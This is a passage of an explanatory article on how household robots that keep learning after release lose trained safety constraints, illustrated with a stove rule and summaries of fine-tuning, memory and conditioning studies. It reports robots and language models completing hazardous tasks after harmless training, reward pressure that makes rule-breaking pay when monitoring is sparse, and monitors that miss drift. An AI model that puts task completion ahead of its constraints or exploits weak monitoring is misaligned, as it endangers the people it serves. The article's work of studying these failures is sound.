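# Keeping values stable in robots that keep learning after deployment

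## Robots that learn after deployment, and what can change in them

Continual learning is learning that continues after a system's release, through the current context, stored memory or changes to the system's parameters. Builders of household robots want it because homes differ and keep changing. But a robot that keeps learning can gradually stop respecting a limit its makers trained into it, even if no one attacks it and no single change looks wrong at the time. Work on this problem draws on robotics, machine learning and AI safety.

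A kitchen robot might be trained not to run the stove when nobody is in the room. That rule is a *constraint*, which is something that training or design keeps a system from doing, or allows only under stated conditions. The robot's *values* are the wider and more stable pattern of what it pursues, avoids and prioritises, as far as its behaviour shows. Using the word does not imply that the robot has an inner life. *Drift* is a lasting change in behaviour that nobody approved and that builds up over many updates or experiences. If a broken sensor makes the robot heat a pan in an empty kitchen one evening, that is a fault rather than drift. The robot has drifted if it learns over several months that its owner likes dinner ready at seven, and ends up heating a pan in the empty kitchen every evening.

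A *policy* controls the helper. It is the learned function that turns what a robot senses and is told into actions. In many recent robots the policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenVLA, an openly available model of this type, has about seven billion of them. The stove rule exists only as a tendency of the whole network to produce some movements and not others, so training on something unrelated can disturb it.

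Many robots and software assistants also have an *experience memory*, a store of past episodes or lessons that the system retrieves to guide new decisions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory from training in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, using the example of a robot placing a mug. While the robot moves, new camera images correct its estimate of the situation and so its next movement. Afterwards, it can store the episode for later use. Neither step changes the robot's weights. Only training on the recorded episodes does, and Gao and colleagues add that new weights need validation before release.

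### Three places where learning can happen

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort continual learning by the place where the adaptation sits.

The first level is learning within a session. The system gathers information from turn to turn and loses it when the session ends. If the owner of a kitchen robot calls out "I'm only next door, keep it simmering", the robot may treat a simmering pot in an empty kitchen as acceptable for the rest of the evening, then return to its usual behavior the next day. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, describes a robot policy called ICRT that learns this way, using a few recent demonstrations as context to perform a new manipulation task without any change to its weights.

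At the second level, the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions. The helper saves a note that the owner was happy with the unattended stock, and retrieves it the next week. Its weights are still the ones its makers tested, but its behaviour can change permanently. "The model is frozen" is therefore weak reassurance about a robot with a memory.

The third level is a change to the network's parameters. The helper, or a training centre that collects its recordings, adjusts them to make the helper more likely to act as it did on the last fifty evenings. The change persists across sessions, and nobody can read it the way they could read a note.

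A single robot can combine all three, and the episodes in its store can later become training data. Each kind of change is harder to undo than the one before. Ending the session clears the first. Undoing the second requires finding the entry that did the damage, and undoing the third requires going back to older weights, which also discards anything useful the robot has learned since.

### The parts that can change

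The policy is only one of the places where a change can matter. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, describe a deployed robot as a bundle of five parts, sₜ = (π, Φ, M, W, B), and write an update as

sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, eₜ, θₜ)

Here eₜ is the experience the robot has gathered since release, E is the procedure that turns experience into changes, and θₜ stands for the settings of that procedure. The step t counts updates, which come hours to months apart. Between updates the five parts stay fixed and the robot simply acts, at intervals of milliseconds to seconds. In the kitchen the five parts look like this:

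| Part | What it does | How a change could reach the stove rule |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (π) | Chooses movements | The arm turns the knob where it used to wait |
| Perception (Φ) | Interprets camera and sensor data | After adapting to dim light, it takes a coat on a chair for a person |
| Memory (M) | Holds skills and past episodes | It supplies ten evenings when unattended simmering went well |
| Task planning (W) | Splits a goal into steps | "Heat the stock" moves ahead of "check that someone is here" |
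| Body model (B) | Tracks the robot's own joints, sensors and wear | It misjudges a worn wrist and leaves the knob short of "off" |

In the perception and body rows, the policy has not learned anything bad. The robot would still hold back in a room it took to be empty, but it acts on wrong information about the room or its own hand. Nguyen and colleagues stress that the parts are coupled, so a new skill in memory may force a change in the policy. They also find that current safeguards largely overlook updates to the body model, a part that software assistants do not have.

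Their formula for what such a robot should achieve over its lifetime adds up the useful work and subtracts two penalties, one for changing faster than anyone can verify and one for losing earlier competence. Separately, it requires the robot to stay inside a safe region at every step. If a designer treats the stove rule as one more piece of earlier competence, enough good dinners can outweigh the penalty for losing it. Making the rule part of the safe region prevents that trade-off.

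### Why builders want robots to learn in use

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the fullest recent argument for learning after release in *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning, which is learning from a reward signal. They call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it, wait until it performs badly and then retrain it. They argue that the real world is richer than any agent can represent or any finite training phase can cover, so no policy available to the agent is best in every situation it will meet. They conclude that if a reward signal is still available after release, the best agent never stops learning, since an agent that keeps using the signal will do better than one that has stopped.

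They give four reasons why a deployed robot's situation keeps changing, and all four apply to a robot in a kitchen. The robot's own actions change what it encounters later, since a household that has its dinner cooked begins to live differently. The surroundings and the hardware also change independently of what the robot does. Goals change, for example when a baby is born or a new regulation takes effect. Finally, the robot encounters things that were not in any training set. Even an industrial arm that repeats one movement loses accuracy as its joints wear. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, the frozen policy fails, while the one that keeps learning maintains its performance.

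Two commercial examples of learning after deployment come from software. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its makers release a newly trained version every one and a half to two hours. With this continual training, the tool made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders learns from each match and brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. So weight changes after release, which Pacchiardi and colleagues class as still under research, are already routine in some commercial software. But both companies get quick and plentiful feedback, and a programmer can dismiss a bad code suggestion with a keystroke.

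Behdin and colleagues concede that a home is different. A robot vacuum cleaner in a factory is surrounded by instruments that score its work, while feedback in a house is sporadic at best. They limit their position to systems with a trustworthy reward signal. The kitchen helper is a borderline case, and its stove rule may well fall outside that limit. If an unattended pot doesn't catch fire, the owner gets dinner and is satisfied, so the available reward favours breaking the rule.

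They also answer the objection that a frozen, thoroughly tested policy is safer. They reply that a frozen policy in a changing world either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, which has its own risks. The first claim seems right, since a helper that cannot adjust to its worn wrist may leave the gas on. But the danger of freezing a policy does not show that a learner keeps its constraints while it adapts. Some of their practical advice would help protect those constraints, such as continuous monitoring and a fallback policy. But they also want developers to treat saved versions of the model as evolving, while guarding a constraint requires an *approved baseline*, a fixed and tested version against which to compare all later ones.

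Household demand adds to the pressure. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) cite user studies in which people preferred robots that learn their habits by observation to robots that need constant instruction. Patel and Chernova expect home robots to do laundry, tidy and prepare meals while users are away or occupied, which is when the stove rule matters most.

### How much deployed robots learn today

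Most robots in use learn very little on their own. Nguyen and colleagues report that most humanoid systems stay static after release, and Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, find the same of robots that run large models on board. Much of the reason is hardware. OpenVLA needs about 14 gigabytes of memory just to run, which meets or exceeds the practical memory of a common robot computer, and training needs more. Learning on the robot competes with movement for power and computing time, while learning in the cloud adds delay and requires a connection. Grover and colleagues call the result an "adaptation gap", in which a long-serving robot works from increasingly outdated assumptions. For very small devices, *What changes after deployment?* (2026) adds that labelled examples are scarce in the field and that nobody can validate what a device has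 learned there before it acts on it.

Deployed robots usually adapt only in small, restricted ways. Some of this adaptation happens at installation, when, as *FlowEval* (2026) describes, practitioners fit an existing model to a new site with a small set of demonstrations. For later changes, Nguyen and colleagues see a trend towards attaching small, reversible modules to a main model that stays unchanged. SplitAdapter, for instance, helps a humanoid carry unfamiliar loads by estimating the object's mass and feeding the estimate to a frozen policy. With a 6-kilogram load outside its training range, it completed 93.3% of tasks, against 60% for a simpler adapter. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) proposes the same division as a design principle, with sensing, reasoning and action frozen in the laboratory and one writable memory for everything new.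 Robots have learned more freely on real hardware, but in research rather than household use. In the DayDreamer experiments, a four-legged robot taught itself to walk in about an hour and adapted to being pushed within ten minutes.

The makers' own statements mostly describe central training. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure trained its humanoid's balance controller entirely in simulation before sending it to the fleet. *Project Go-Big* describes Figure's work with a property company that owns more than 100,000 homes to collect a large set of human-behaviour data for training before release. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots, which had learned from human-behaviour data before entering the test homes, completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a model trained without that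 data.

1X, the maker of the home robot NEO, uses stronger language. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise a memory that carries over between conversations, company experts who guide the robot through chores it does not know, and abilities that grow "with every software update". In a January 2026 press release, 1X announced that NEO was "starting to learn on its own". The memory is second-level learning in a consumer product. The software updates are third-level learning that passes through the company, so 1X can test new weights before release, but a weakened constraint would reach every robot at once. There is still little experience from ordinary homes. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla has moved customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027, with AI among the reasons.

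NEO also has "no go" zones, parts of the home that the robot will never enter, according to The Robot Report. A designer can build such a zone as a boundary on a map that separate navigation software checks. Nothing the policy learns can then change the boundary, though the robot could still enter the zone if it misjudged its own position. A designer can also train the zone into the policy's weights, where later learning could change it as easily as the stove rule.

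### Losing a skill, losing a constraint, changing a value

*Forgetting* is the loss of an earlier learned behaviour caused by learning something new. Researchers have studied it mainly as a loss of skill, as when the helper learns to make dumplings and can no longer fold towels. Current tests detect this well, because repeating the old tasks and counting successes is enough. SkillsCrafter, a method that gives each new skill its own small set of added weights, averaged 52.0% success and 16.0% forgetting over 18 manipulation skills, compared with 20.8% forgetting for its strongest rival. Two common remedies are *replay*, which mixes old examples into new training, and *anchoring*, which penalises or forbids updates that move a system too far from an approved version. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some forgetting is useful, since a robot with a new hand should drop the calibration of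 the old one.

A robot that loses a constraint may still get better at everything the skill tests measure. To detect the loss, a tester has to set up the forbidden situation and watch what the robot does. This usually means giving it hazardous instructions and recording its *unsafe rate*, the share of them that it carries out. Such tests exist, but developers mostly run them before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who call this kind of loss guardrail degradation, object that a release-time test describes a system that has since changed, and that monitors tuned to the released version have the same weakness. They want evaluators to track the whole course of a system's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues found no standard benchmark for robots under continuous change, and no existing system that explicitly treats safety-critical abilities as *protected behaviours*, which no update may make worse.

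Memory tests have a similar limitation. A tester can confirm that the stove rule is still stored word for word in the helper's memory. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that accurate storage does not guarantee that a system will retrieve an entry or use it in a decision.

A change of value is harder to detect than either, because it may not break any rule on the list. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do), and warn that changing one propensity can shift another that seems unrelated. Suppose the helper is praised all winter for punctual dinners and learns to put speed ahead of caution. It never lights the burner in an empty room, so its unsafe rate on the stove test is zero. But it has started to leave the deep fryer on, and it no longer waits for the toddler to move before carrying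 a hot pan across the floor. A tester would find this only by comparing the helper with its approved baseline across many situations that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

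## How new training weakens an old constraint

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those in the training examples. For each weight, a program calculates how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Together these rates form the *gradient*, and each update moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to a network that already works, usually with far fewer examples.

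Suppose the kitchen robot's makers fine-tune it to cook soup. The robot uses the same weights to cook soup and to follow the stove rule, but the loss measures only how well it cooks soup, so the loss does not rise when the rule weakens. People also rarely ask the robot to cook in an empty kitchen, so the new recordings contain few examples, if any, that would strengthen the rule again.

### An example with two weights

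Imagine a much simpler robot that decides whether to turn the stove knob by calculating a score:

score = w₁ × (someone has asked for food) + w₂ × (the kitchen is empty)

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the robot turns the knob when the score is above zero. In the approved version, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1.5. The score is 1 when the owner is in the room, so the robot cooks, and −0.5 when the kitchen is empty, so the robot waits.

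The owner complains that the robot hesitates. The makers record some evenings with the owner present and train the robot towards a score of 2 on them, using the loss ½(score − 2)². Because the kitchen is occupied in every recording, the score equals w₁, the slope for w₁ is w₁ − 2, and the slope for w₂ is zero. If each update subtracts 0.2 times the slope, the numbers change like this:

| Updates | w₁ | w₂ | Score with owner present | Score in empty kitchen |
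|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 | −1.50 | 1.20 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 1.36 | −1.50 | 1.36 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 1.49 | −1.50 | 1.49 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.59 | −1.50 | 1.59 | +0.09 |

After the fourth update, the robot lights the burner in an empty kitchen, even though w₂, the weight that encodes the rule, has not changed. Each update improved the robot at its task and was smaller than the one before. A tester who watched only what the robot did in an empty kitchen would have noticed nothing during the first three updates.

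The new task and the old rule are compatible here. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −2.5, the robot would cook promptly for its owner and still wait in an empty kitchen. Training on occupied kitchens cannot reach this solution because it never changes w₂. After the first update, a single empty-kitchen example with a target of −0.5 would lower both weights by 0.04 and start moving the pair towards the solution.

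### Why a large network does not escape the problem

Harmless fine-tuning often damages safety in language models, even though a network with billions of weights might seem to have room to learn a new task without disturbing a safety constraint. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if updates pointed in random directions, they would almost never touch the few directions on which a constraint depends, and it offers a theory of why the damage still occurs.

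In the two-weight robot, the damage starts at once because the soup update moves w₁ and the empty-kitchen score depends on w₁. Springer and colleagues focus on updates that at first miss the sensitive directions. The gradient changes as the weights change, and the curvature of the new task's loss can turn later updates toward those directions. Under their conditions, movement in those directions grows with the square of training time, and the harm grows with the square of that movement. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the harm by about sixteen, so a harmless first update is weak evidence that the hundredth will be harmless.

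The proof covers only the early part of training and, in its main form, assumes a model that starts out perfectly aligned. In tests on two small language models, Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions. They also built a score that measures how much an update overlaps with those directions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. It worked poorly for LoRA, which uses fewer resources by training only a small set of added weights. The experiments did not test the fourth-power law.

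Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how quickly the loss can happen. They trained versions of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to refuse harmful requests, which brought the unsafe rate on a standard test to 0%. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 everyday instructions with no harmful content, and the unsafe rate rose to as much as 85.7%. A Llama model that had received about forty times as much safety training still reached 59.6%. Fine-tuning damaged ordinary knowledge much less. Accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in a comparable Llama model.

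Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of safety on a few training examples whose gradients conflict with it. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the Llama models on the 100 examples with the least conflict, and the models still ended with unsafe rates between 53% and 71%. Conflict made the loss of safety worse in most comparisons but was not necessary for it. If the same holds for robots, deleting suspicious recordings from a household's data will not be enough to protect the stove rule.

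The new training had mostly masked the refusals rather than erased them. When Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one, they recovered 96.9% of the margin by which refusal had outweighed compliance. Retraining on just ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to 0%. Repair takes little data in such cases, provided that someone notices the damage.

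Robots lose skills in a similar way. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught a vision-language-action model five tasks in sequence on a physical robot arm, without reusing old data. When they trained the model on each task alone, it scored 100 and 97.5 out of 100 on the first two. After the full sequence, it scored 20 and 0. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also reports heavy forgetting without old data in simulation, but the models regained the lost skills after roughly a tenth or less of the original training.

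Zhu and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from simulation studies, in which robots that learned by reinforcement from their own attempts kept their old skills. They reply that the simulated tasks resemble one another too closely and may overlap with the models' earlier training data. All of this work measures skills rather than constraints.

### The pressure to finish

In the two-weight example, the rule is lost by accident. Training can also work directly against a constraint if the robot gets credit for finishing tasks and the constraint sometimes stops it from finishing. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes a household-robot competition in which the score depends only on where the target objects end up. A robot can hit the furniture or damage an object on the way and still get full marks. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked 24 robot policies on existing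 simulated tasks and also found unsafe behaviour in runs that counted as successful.

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the robot's reward, but the robot may still score higher by breaking the rule. Suppose a finished dinner earns one point and an unattended burner loses five, but the monitoring software catches only one unattended burner in ten. The expected penalty is then half a point, less than the point earned for dinner. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, note that such penalties often leave some violations in place or make a robot too cautious. Their method pursues reward only where the robot can stay safe, and trains it to recover when it gets close to danger. It cut safety costs by 57% on average across five benchmarks. *SafeDojo* (2026) also separates safety from reward, by predicting dangerous contact separately from task progress and setting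 a limit on it. Both methods still require someone to have defined the hazard.

Even without an explicit reward, training favours finishing tasks if every demonstration in the dataset ends with a finished task. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) showed this in software agents in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, by fine-tuning language models on harmless examples of web browsing and coding. Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate rose from 2% to 22% on ordinary web tasks and from 24% to 62% on harmful ones, while its refusals fell from 32% to 8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, trained on code, went from completing 50% of harmful tasks to completing 78%.

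They also found that after training on web tasks, Qwen2.5-7B refused 13% of harmful tasks, up from 3%, but completed 57% of them, up from 14%. Before training, it had usually neither refused nor succeeded, so much of its apparent safety was due to its inability to do the tasks.

This effect can also occur without weight changes. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes software agents that revised a library of written skills using feedback from harmless tasks. Their success rate on those tasks rose by 9.6 percentage points on average, but they also carried out more harmful requests.

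### Robots trained only on safe tasks

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies the difference between incompetence and restraint in robots, using pairs of simulated scenes that require almost the same movement but differ in whether the movement is acceptable. In one scene the robot is told to put a power bank on a tray, and in the other it is told to put the power bank on a cooktop. If a robot does the first but refuses the second, clumsiness doesn't explain its refusal.

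The full collection has 51 hazardous tasks covering food, property, chemical, privacy, fire, personal and electrical risks. For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used ten pairs of safe and hazardous tasks and four vision-language-action models: OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter, NORA and π0. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 demonstrations of only the safe tasks. As the models improved on these, they also completed more of the hazardous tasks. By the end, π0, the strongest of the four, succeeded in 36% of safe trials and 33% of hazardous trials.

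Even these figures understate the danger, because they don't count a trial in which the robot drops the power bank just above the cooktop. Chen and colleagues also recorded how often a robot reached the point where harm was imminent, which π0 did in 61% of hazardous trials. Counting only completed hazards would have made NORA look safer than VLA-Adapter when the task was to push an object into a power outlet. NORA completed the hazard 34% of the time, against 36% for VLA-Adapter, but reached the point of imminent harm 62% of the time, against 46%.

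They then repeated the test with π0 on a Franka Panda, a physical robot arm, running 100 trials for each instruction. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the power strip was disconnected and the cigarette was unlit. They compared the model trained only on safe tasks with one also trained on refusals. Software generated the refusal examples, in which the arm starts the task, approaches the objects and then returns to its resting position. The training mixture had one refusal for every safe demonstration.

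| Task family | Safe success, safe-only training | Hazard completed, safe-only training | Safe success, with refusals | Hazard completed, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaners | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
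| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

This is a large improvement with almost no average loss of usefulness, although success fell in two of the five families. In simulation, the refusals also cut π0's hazardous completions from 33% to 4%. Most of the remaining failures were in pairs where the safe and hazardous scenes look alike and call for nearly the same movement, such as handing different objects to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had partly learned to recognise surface patterns. On the physical arm, the baby task fell to 0%, but that test used one set of objects on one table. The stove rule also involves scenes that are hard to tell apart, since an empty kitchen looks much like one whose owner is just out of view.

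Chen and colleagues suggest that training on movements may bypass safety knowledge that the underlying model already has. Their evidence comes from a separate vision-language model that they placed in front of the robot as a judge. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test but missed every hazard to property. Because the judge was a different model from the ones controlling the robots, this is only indirect evidence about what the robots' own networks contain.

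The robot policies in HazardArena had learned to act but had little training in refusing, so they had few constraints to forget. They were harmless at first mainly because they were clumsy, and as they became more skilled, their restraint did not keep up. The language models in Guo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, had learned to refuse and then stopped refusing. A robot maker needs to know which of these has happened, because ten examples may be enough to restore a constraint that training has masked, but a constraint that was never there has to be taught from the beginning. Chen and colleagues kept the number of refusals equal to the number of safe demonstrations, so the smallest number of refusals that would work is unknown.

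### When lessons spread

Before release, developers can remove training examples that teach a model bad habits and add ones that give it practice in following its constraints. After release, the examples come from whatever people ask the system to do. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay about language-model agents, treats this as another phase of training in which the objective is to do well at the job. It compares the risk to the way billing by the hour can make workers less honest about how they spend their time. The essay argues that the danger is greatest when updates can move a system arbitrarily far from the version its makers tested and nobody can read what has changed. It expresses cautious optimism that regular retraining on the intended character would help.

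Screening the training data may not restore control. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on invented records of an agent using software tools, then testing it in a scenario where it could leak information. The original model leaked in 4.6% of runs. Training on adversarial records raised the rate to about 24%, and it was still about 24% when those records were filtered to keep only benign behaviour. Even records that were benign from the start raised it to 15.5%. The effect varied with the data, since ToolACE, an existing tool-use dataset, raised the rate only to 7.3%.

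Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, studied how far the effects of harmful training spread in a vision-language model. They used Gemma3-4B, which takes images and text and produces text. Robot builders start from this kind of model, but it is not itself a robot. They fine-tuned it for one pass over about 1,500 photographs of faces paired with racist answers to questions about them, then asked it about 250 ordinary pictures unrelated to the training topic. Another model rated the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question.

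The average score rose from 1.4 before training to 70.7 after it, but reached only 41.2 on questions without pictures. The gap was wider with the smallest set of trainable weights, where the score was 39.1 with pictures and 1.2 without. In that case, a tester who used only text would have concluded that almost nothing was wrong. Anyone who checks a robot's constraints by typing questions to it could make the same mistake.

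Gulati and Raval also varied the share of harmful examples. They report a score of 39.12 when a tenth of the data was harmful, which would mean that this share does more than half the damage of training on entirely harmful data. But the score and its margin of error exactly match the result for the smallest set of trainable weights, so one of the two may be a copying error. The general pattern that damage grows more slowly than the share of harmful examples needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

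Ten directions accounted for 60–70% of the variation in the network's activity during misaligned answers. Gulati and Raval take this to mean that the harmful change is compact and that developers could monitor it. But they analysed the fine-tuned model's activity rather than how it differed from the original model's, so some of that concentration may be present in any model of this type.

Neither of their two repairs fully worked. A second round of fine-tuning, on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated topic, lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8. Steering, which subtracts the average difference between the damaged and original models' activity while the model runs, lowered it to 50.4 at best. The same steering strength at a different layer left it at 69.1. Guo and colleagues got a complete recovery with far fewer examples, perhaps because their examples trained refusal directly and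 because harmless data had caused the damage they were repairing.

### From one training run to months of use

A robot that learns in a home gets many small updates from mostly harmless data. Neither HazardArena nor the narrow fine-tuning study tested this kind of training. Chen and colleagues ran one round of training on a fixed set of demonstrations, and Gulati and Raval state that they did not examine repeated cycles. Their harmful examples were also far more extreme than anything a family is likely to record at home.

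HazardArena is more relevant to ordinary use than the narrow study. A household that records only its successful dinners produces something close to safe-only training data, and HazardArena suggests that a robot could become more dangerous just by getting better at cooking. The narrow study is relevant if some of the recordings show people breaking the rule, such as an owner who often leaves a pot simmering and goes next door. It suggests the robot might then become careless about more than pots, but nobody has shown this with such mild examples.

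The closest evidence on gradual loss comes from Guo and colleagues' tests of LoRA, which resembles the small add-on modules that robot builders increasingly favour. One Qwen model had an unsafe rate of 0.1% after LoRA training on 100 harmless examples and 21.2% after training on 5,000, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 74.1% to 71.6%. These were separate training runs on a language model, not one robot followed over time. Still, a developer who tested the constraint after the first 100 examples and only general ability after that would have seen little sign of a problem.

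## How associations and stored experience weaken a constraint

A robot can also lose a constraint without fine-tuning. *Associative learning* links events that occur together, such as a cue and a harm. A robot that learns this way can acquire a constraint from experience and gradually lose it through later experience. An experience memory can have a similar effect on a system whose weights never change, and most of the measurements come from such systems.

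### Three learning rules

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when both are active at once. Engineers usually write his rule as

Δw = η × x × y

Here w is the strength of the connection, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving cells, and η is the learning rate. Suppose the sending cell responds to an unattended stove and the receiving cell makes the kitchen robot back away. If x and y both equal 1 each time this happens and η is 0.1, a connection that starts at 0 reaches 1 after ten occasions and 2 after twenty. The rule doesn't limit this growth and can't reverse it unless activity can be negative.

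In 1982 Erkki Oja added a term that keeps the connection within bounds:

Δw = η × y × (x − y × w)

With the same numbers, each occasion closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so the connection reaches 0.65 after ten occasions and 0.88 after twenty. The connection weakens when the robot backs away from something else while no stove is in view (x = 0, y = 1).

Neither rule checks whether the expected harm arrived. Once the sight of the stove is enough to make the robot back away, x and y are active together, and the connection holds or grows even on evenings when nothing goes wrong. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's rule of 1972, which describes conditioning in animals, does make the check:

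ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between one cue and an outcome. ΣV is the sum of these strengths for all the cues present, and it is the prediction. λ is the strength that the actual outcome supports, and it is zero if the outcome does not occur. α and β set the speed of learning and depend on the cue and the outcome. An unexpected harm raises V. When an expected harm does not occur, V falls, which psychologists call *extinction*.

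### Robots that learn what to avoid

Zins and An, engineers at Michigan Technological University, applied Hebb's rule to a physical robot in *Reproducing Fear Conditioning of Rats with Unmanned Ground Vehicles and Neuromorphic Systems*. The robot is a ground vehicle on a vibrating platform, with a camera that detects a light. The vibration replaces the electric shock used in experiments on rats, and a built-in connection makes the vehicle drive away from it at 0.3 metres per second. At first, the connection between the light detector and the movement neuron is too weak to have any effect. When light and vibration occur together, both neurons fire and the connection strengthens, until the light alone makes the vehicle move. The vehicle needed no pretraining or labelled examples.

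The rule in that experiment has no term that weakens a connection, so once the light alone fires the movement neuron, each harmless flash should strengthen the fear a little more.

Liu, Bai and An (2025), in *Replicating associative learning of rodents with a neuromorphic robot*, used Oja's rule and only 19 artificial neurons. Their robot explored a circular arena where it encountered a red wall and road bumpers together. After several encounters, it turned away from red even when it felt no bump. In both robots, the engineers built in the aversion to vibration, and the robot learned what predicts vibration. A household robot could similarly learn which situations come before smoke or a burn.

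In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026) used Hebbian rules to update the weights of a walking controller throughout its operation in simulation. An evolutionary search chose a separate rule for each connection. Without a limit, the weights grew indefinitely. Dividing each layer's weights by the largest one prevented this and raised the average score on a running task from 3,370 to 6,385.

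The weights' behavior depended on the timing of the updates. When they were updated at every step, they oscillated in time with the gait, and the simulated runner could no longer move once the experimenters paused learning. When they were updated a quarter as often, using activity averaged over ten steps, they settled, and pausing learning did little harm. After the runner collided with a hanging 50-kilogram load, the weights shifted and then returned to almost the same values.

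Freezing the weights to hold a robot to its approved baseline would cripple the first kind of controller, so that robot's baseline has to include the learning rule and the range of weights the rule produces. Slower updates don't guarantee that the weights will settle. On a simulated four-legged Unitree Go1, they settled in only 9 of the 25 successful runs with slow updates. When a simulated walker had to cope with a shortened leg, the weights kept oscillating in every run. Dittrich and colleagues studied gaits, which have a physical rhythm to return to, whereas nothing comparable would bring a robot back to a stove rule.

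### A danger association that fades on quiet evenings

Suppose the kitchen robot's caution about the stove rests on a Rescorla-Wagner association that starts at 1, and the robot refuses to run the stove in an empty kitchen as long as the value is at least 0.5. Its owner often leaves a pot simmering and goes next door, and the robot sees that nothing happens. With α × β = 0.1 and no other cues, each uneventful use reduces the association by a tenth of its remaining strength.

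| Uneventful uses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger association | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

After the seventh use, the robot is willing to light the burner in an empty kitchen itself, although the stove is as dangerous as before. If one unattended use in 1,000 starts a fire, seven uses in a row will pass without a fire 99.3% of the time, compared with 100% for a perfectly safe stove. Seven uses without a fire are therefore almost no evidence that the stove is safe, but they cut the association by half.

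At the same learning rate, one fire would raise the association from 0.48 to only 0.53, and the next quiet evening would bring it back below 0.5. A designer can make harmful outcomes count for more, since β and λ may differ between outcomes, but this helps only after the first fire.

Animals do not lose the original learning so completely. Ivan Pavlov saw extinguished responses return after a rest, an effect called spontaneous recovery. In experiments on renewal, a rat learns to fear a tone in one chamber and loses the fear in another, but the fear often returns when the rat goes back to the first chamber. A few shocks without the tone can also restore the fear, and animals often relearn an association faster than they first learned it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't predict this pattern because it represents each association with a single number. Many researchers conclude that extinction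 adds a second memory, tied to a place and time, which suppresses the first.

If a robot stores its caution only as a number, the caution can't be recovered once the number falls, unless somebody has saved the old value. A large neural network may be more like the rat, since Guo and colleagues found that new training had mostly masked a language model's refusals. Masking would make repair easier, but it could also mislead a tester, because a robot that learned caution in the maker's laboratory and lost it in a kitchen might become cautious again when tested in the laboratory.

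### Harmless memories and hazardous instructions

Most current household agents with an experience memory store lessons in words rather than storing a danger association as a number. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how harmless lessons affect such agents. Their agents are language models with fixed weights that plan tasks as text in a simulated household. After a task, the system condenses the episode into a short lesson and stores it. When a new instruction arrives, software retrieves the three most relevant lessons and gives them to the model with the instruction.

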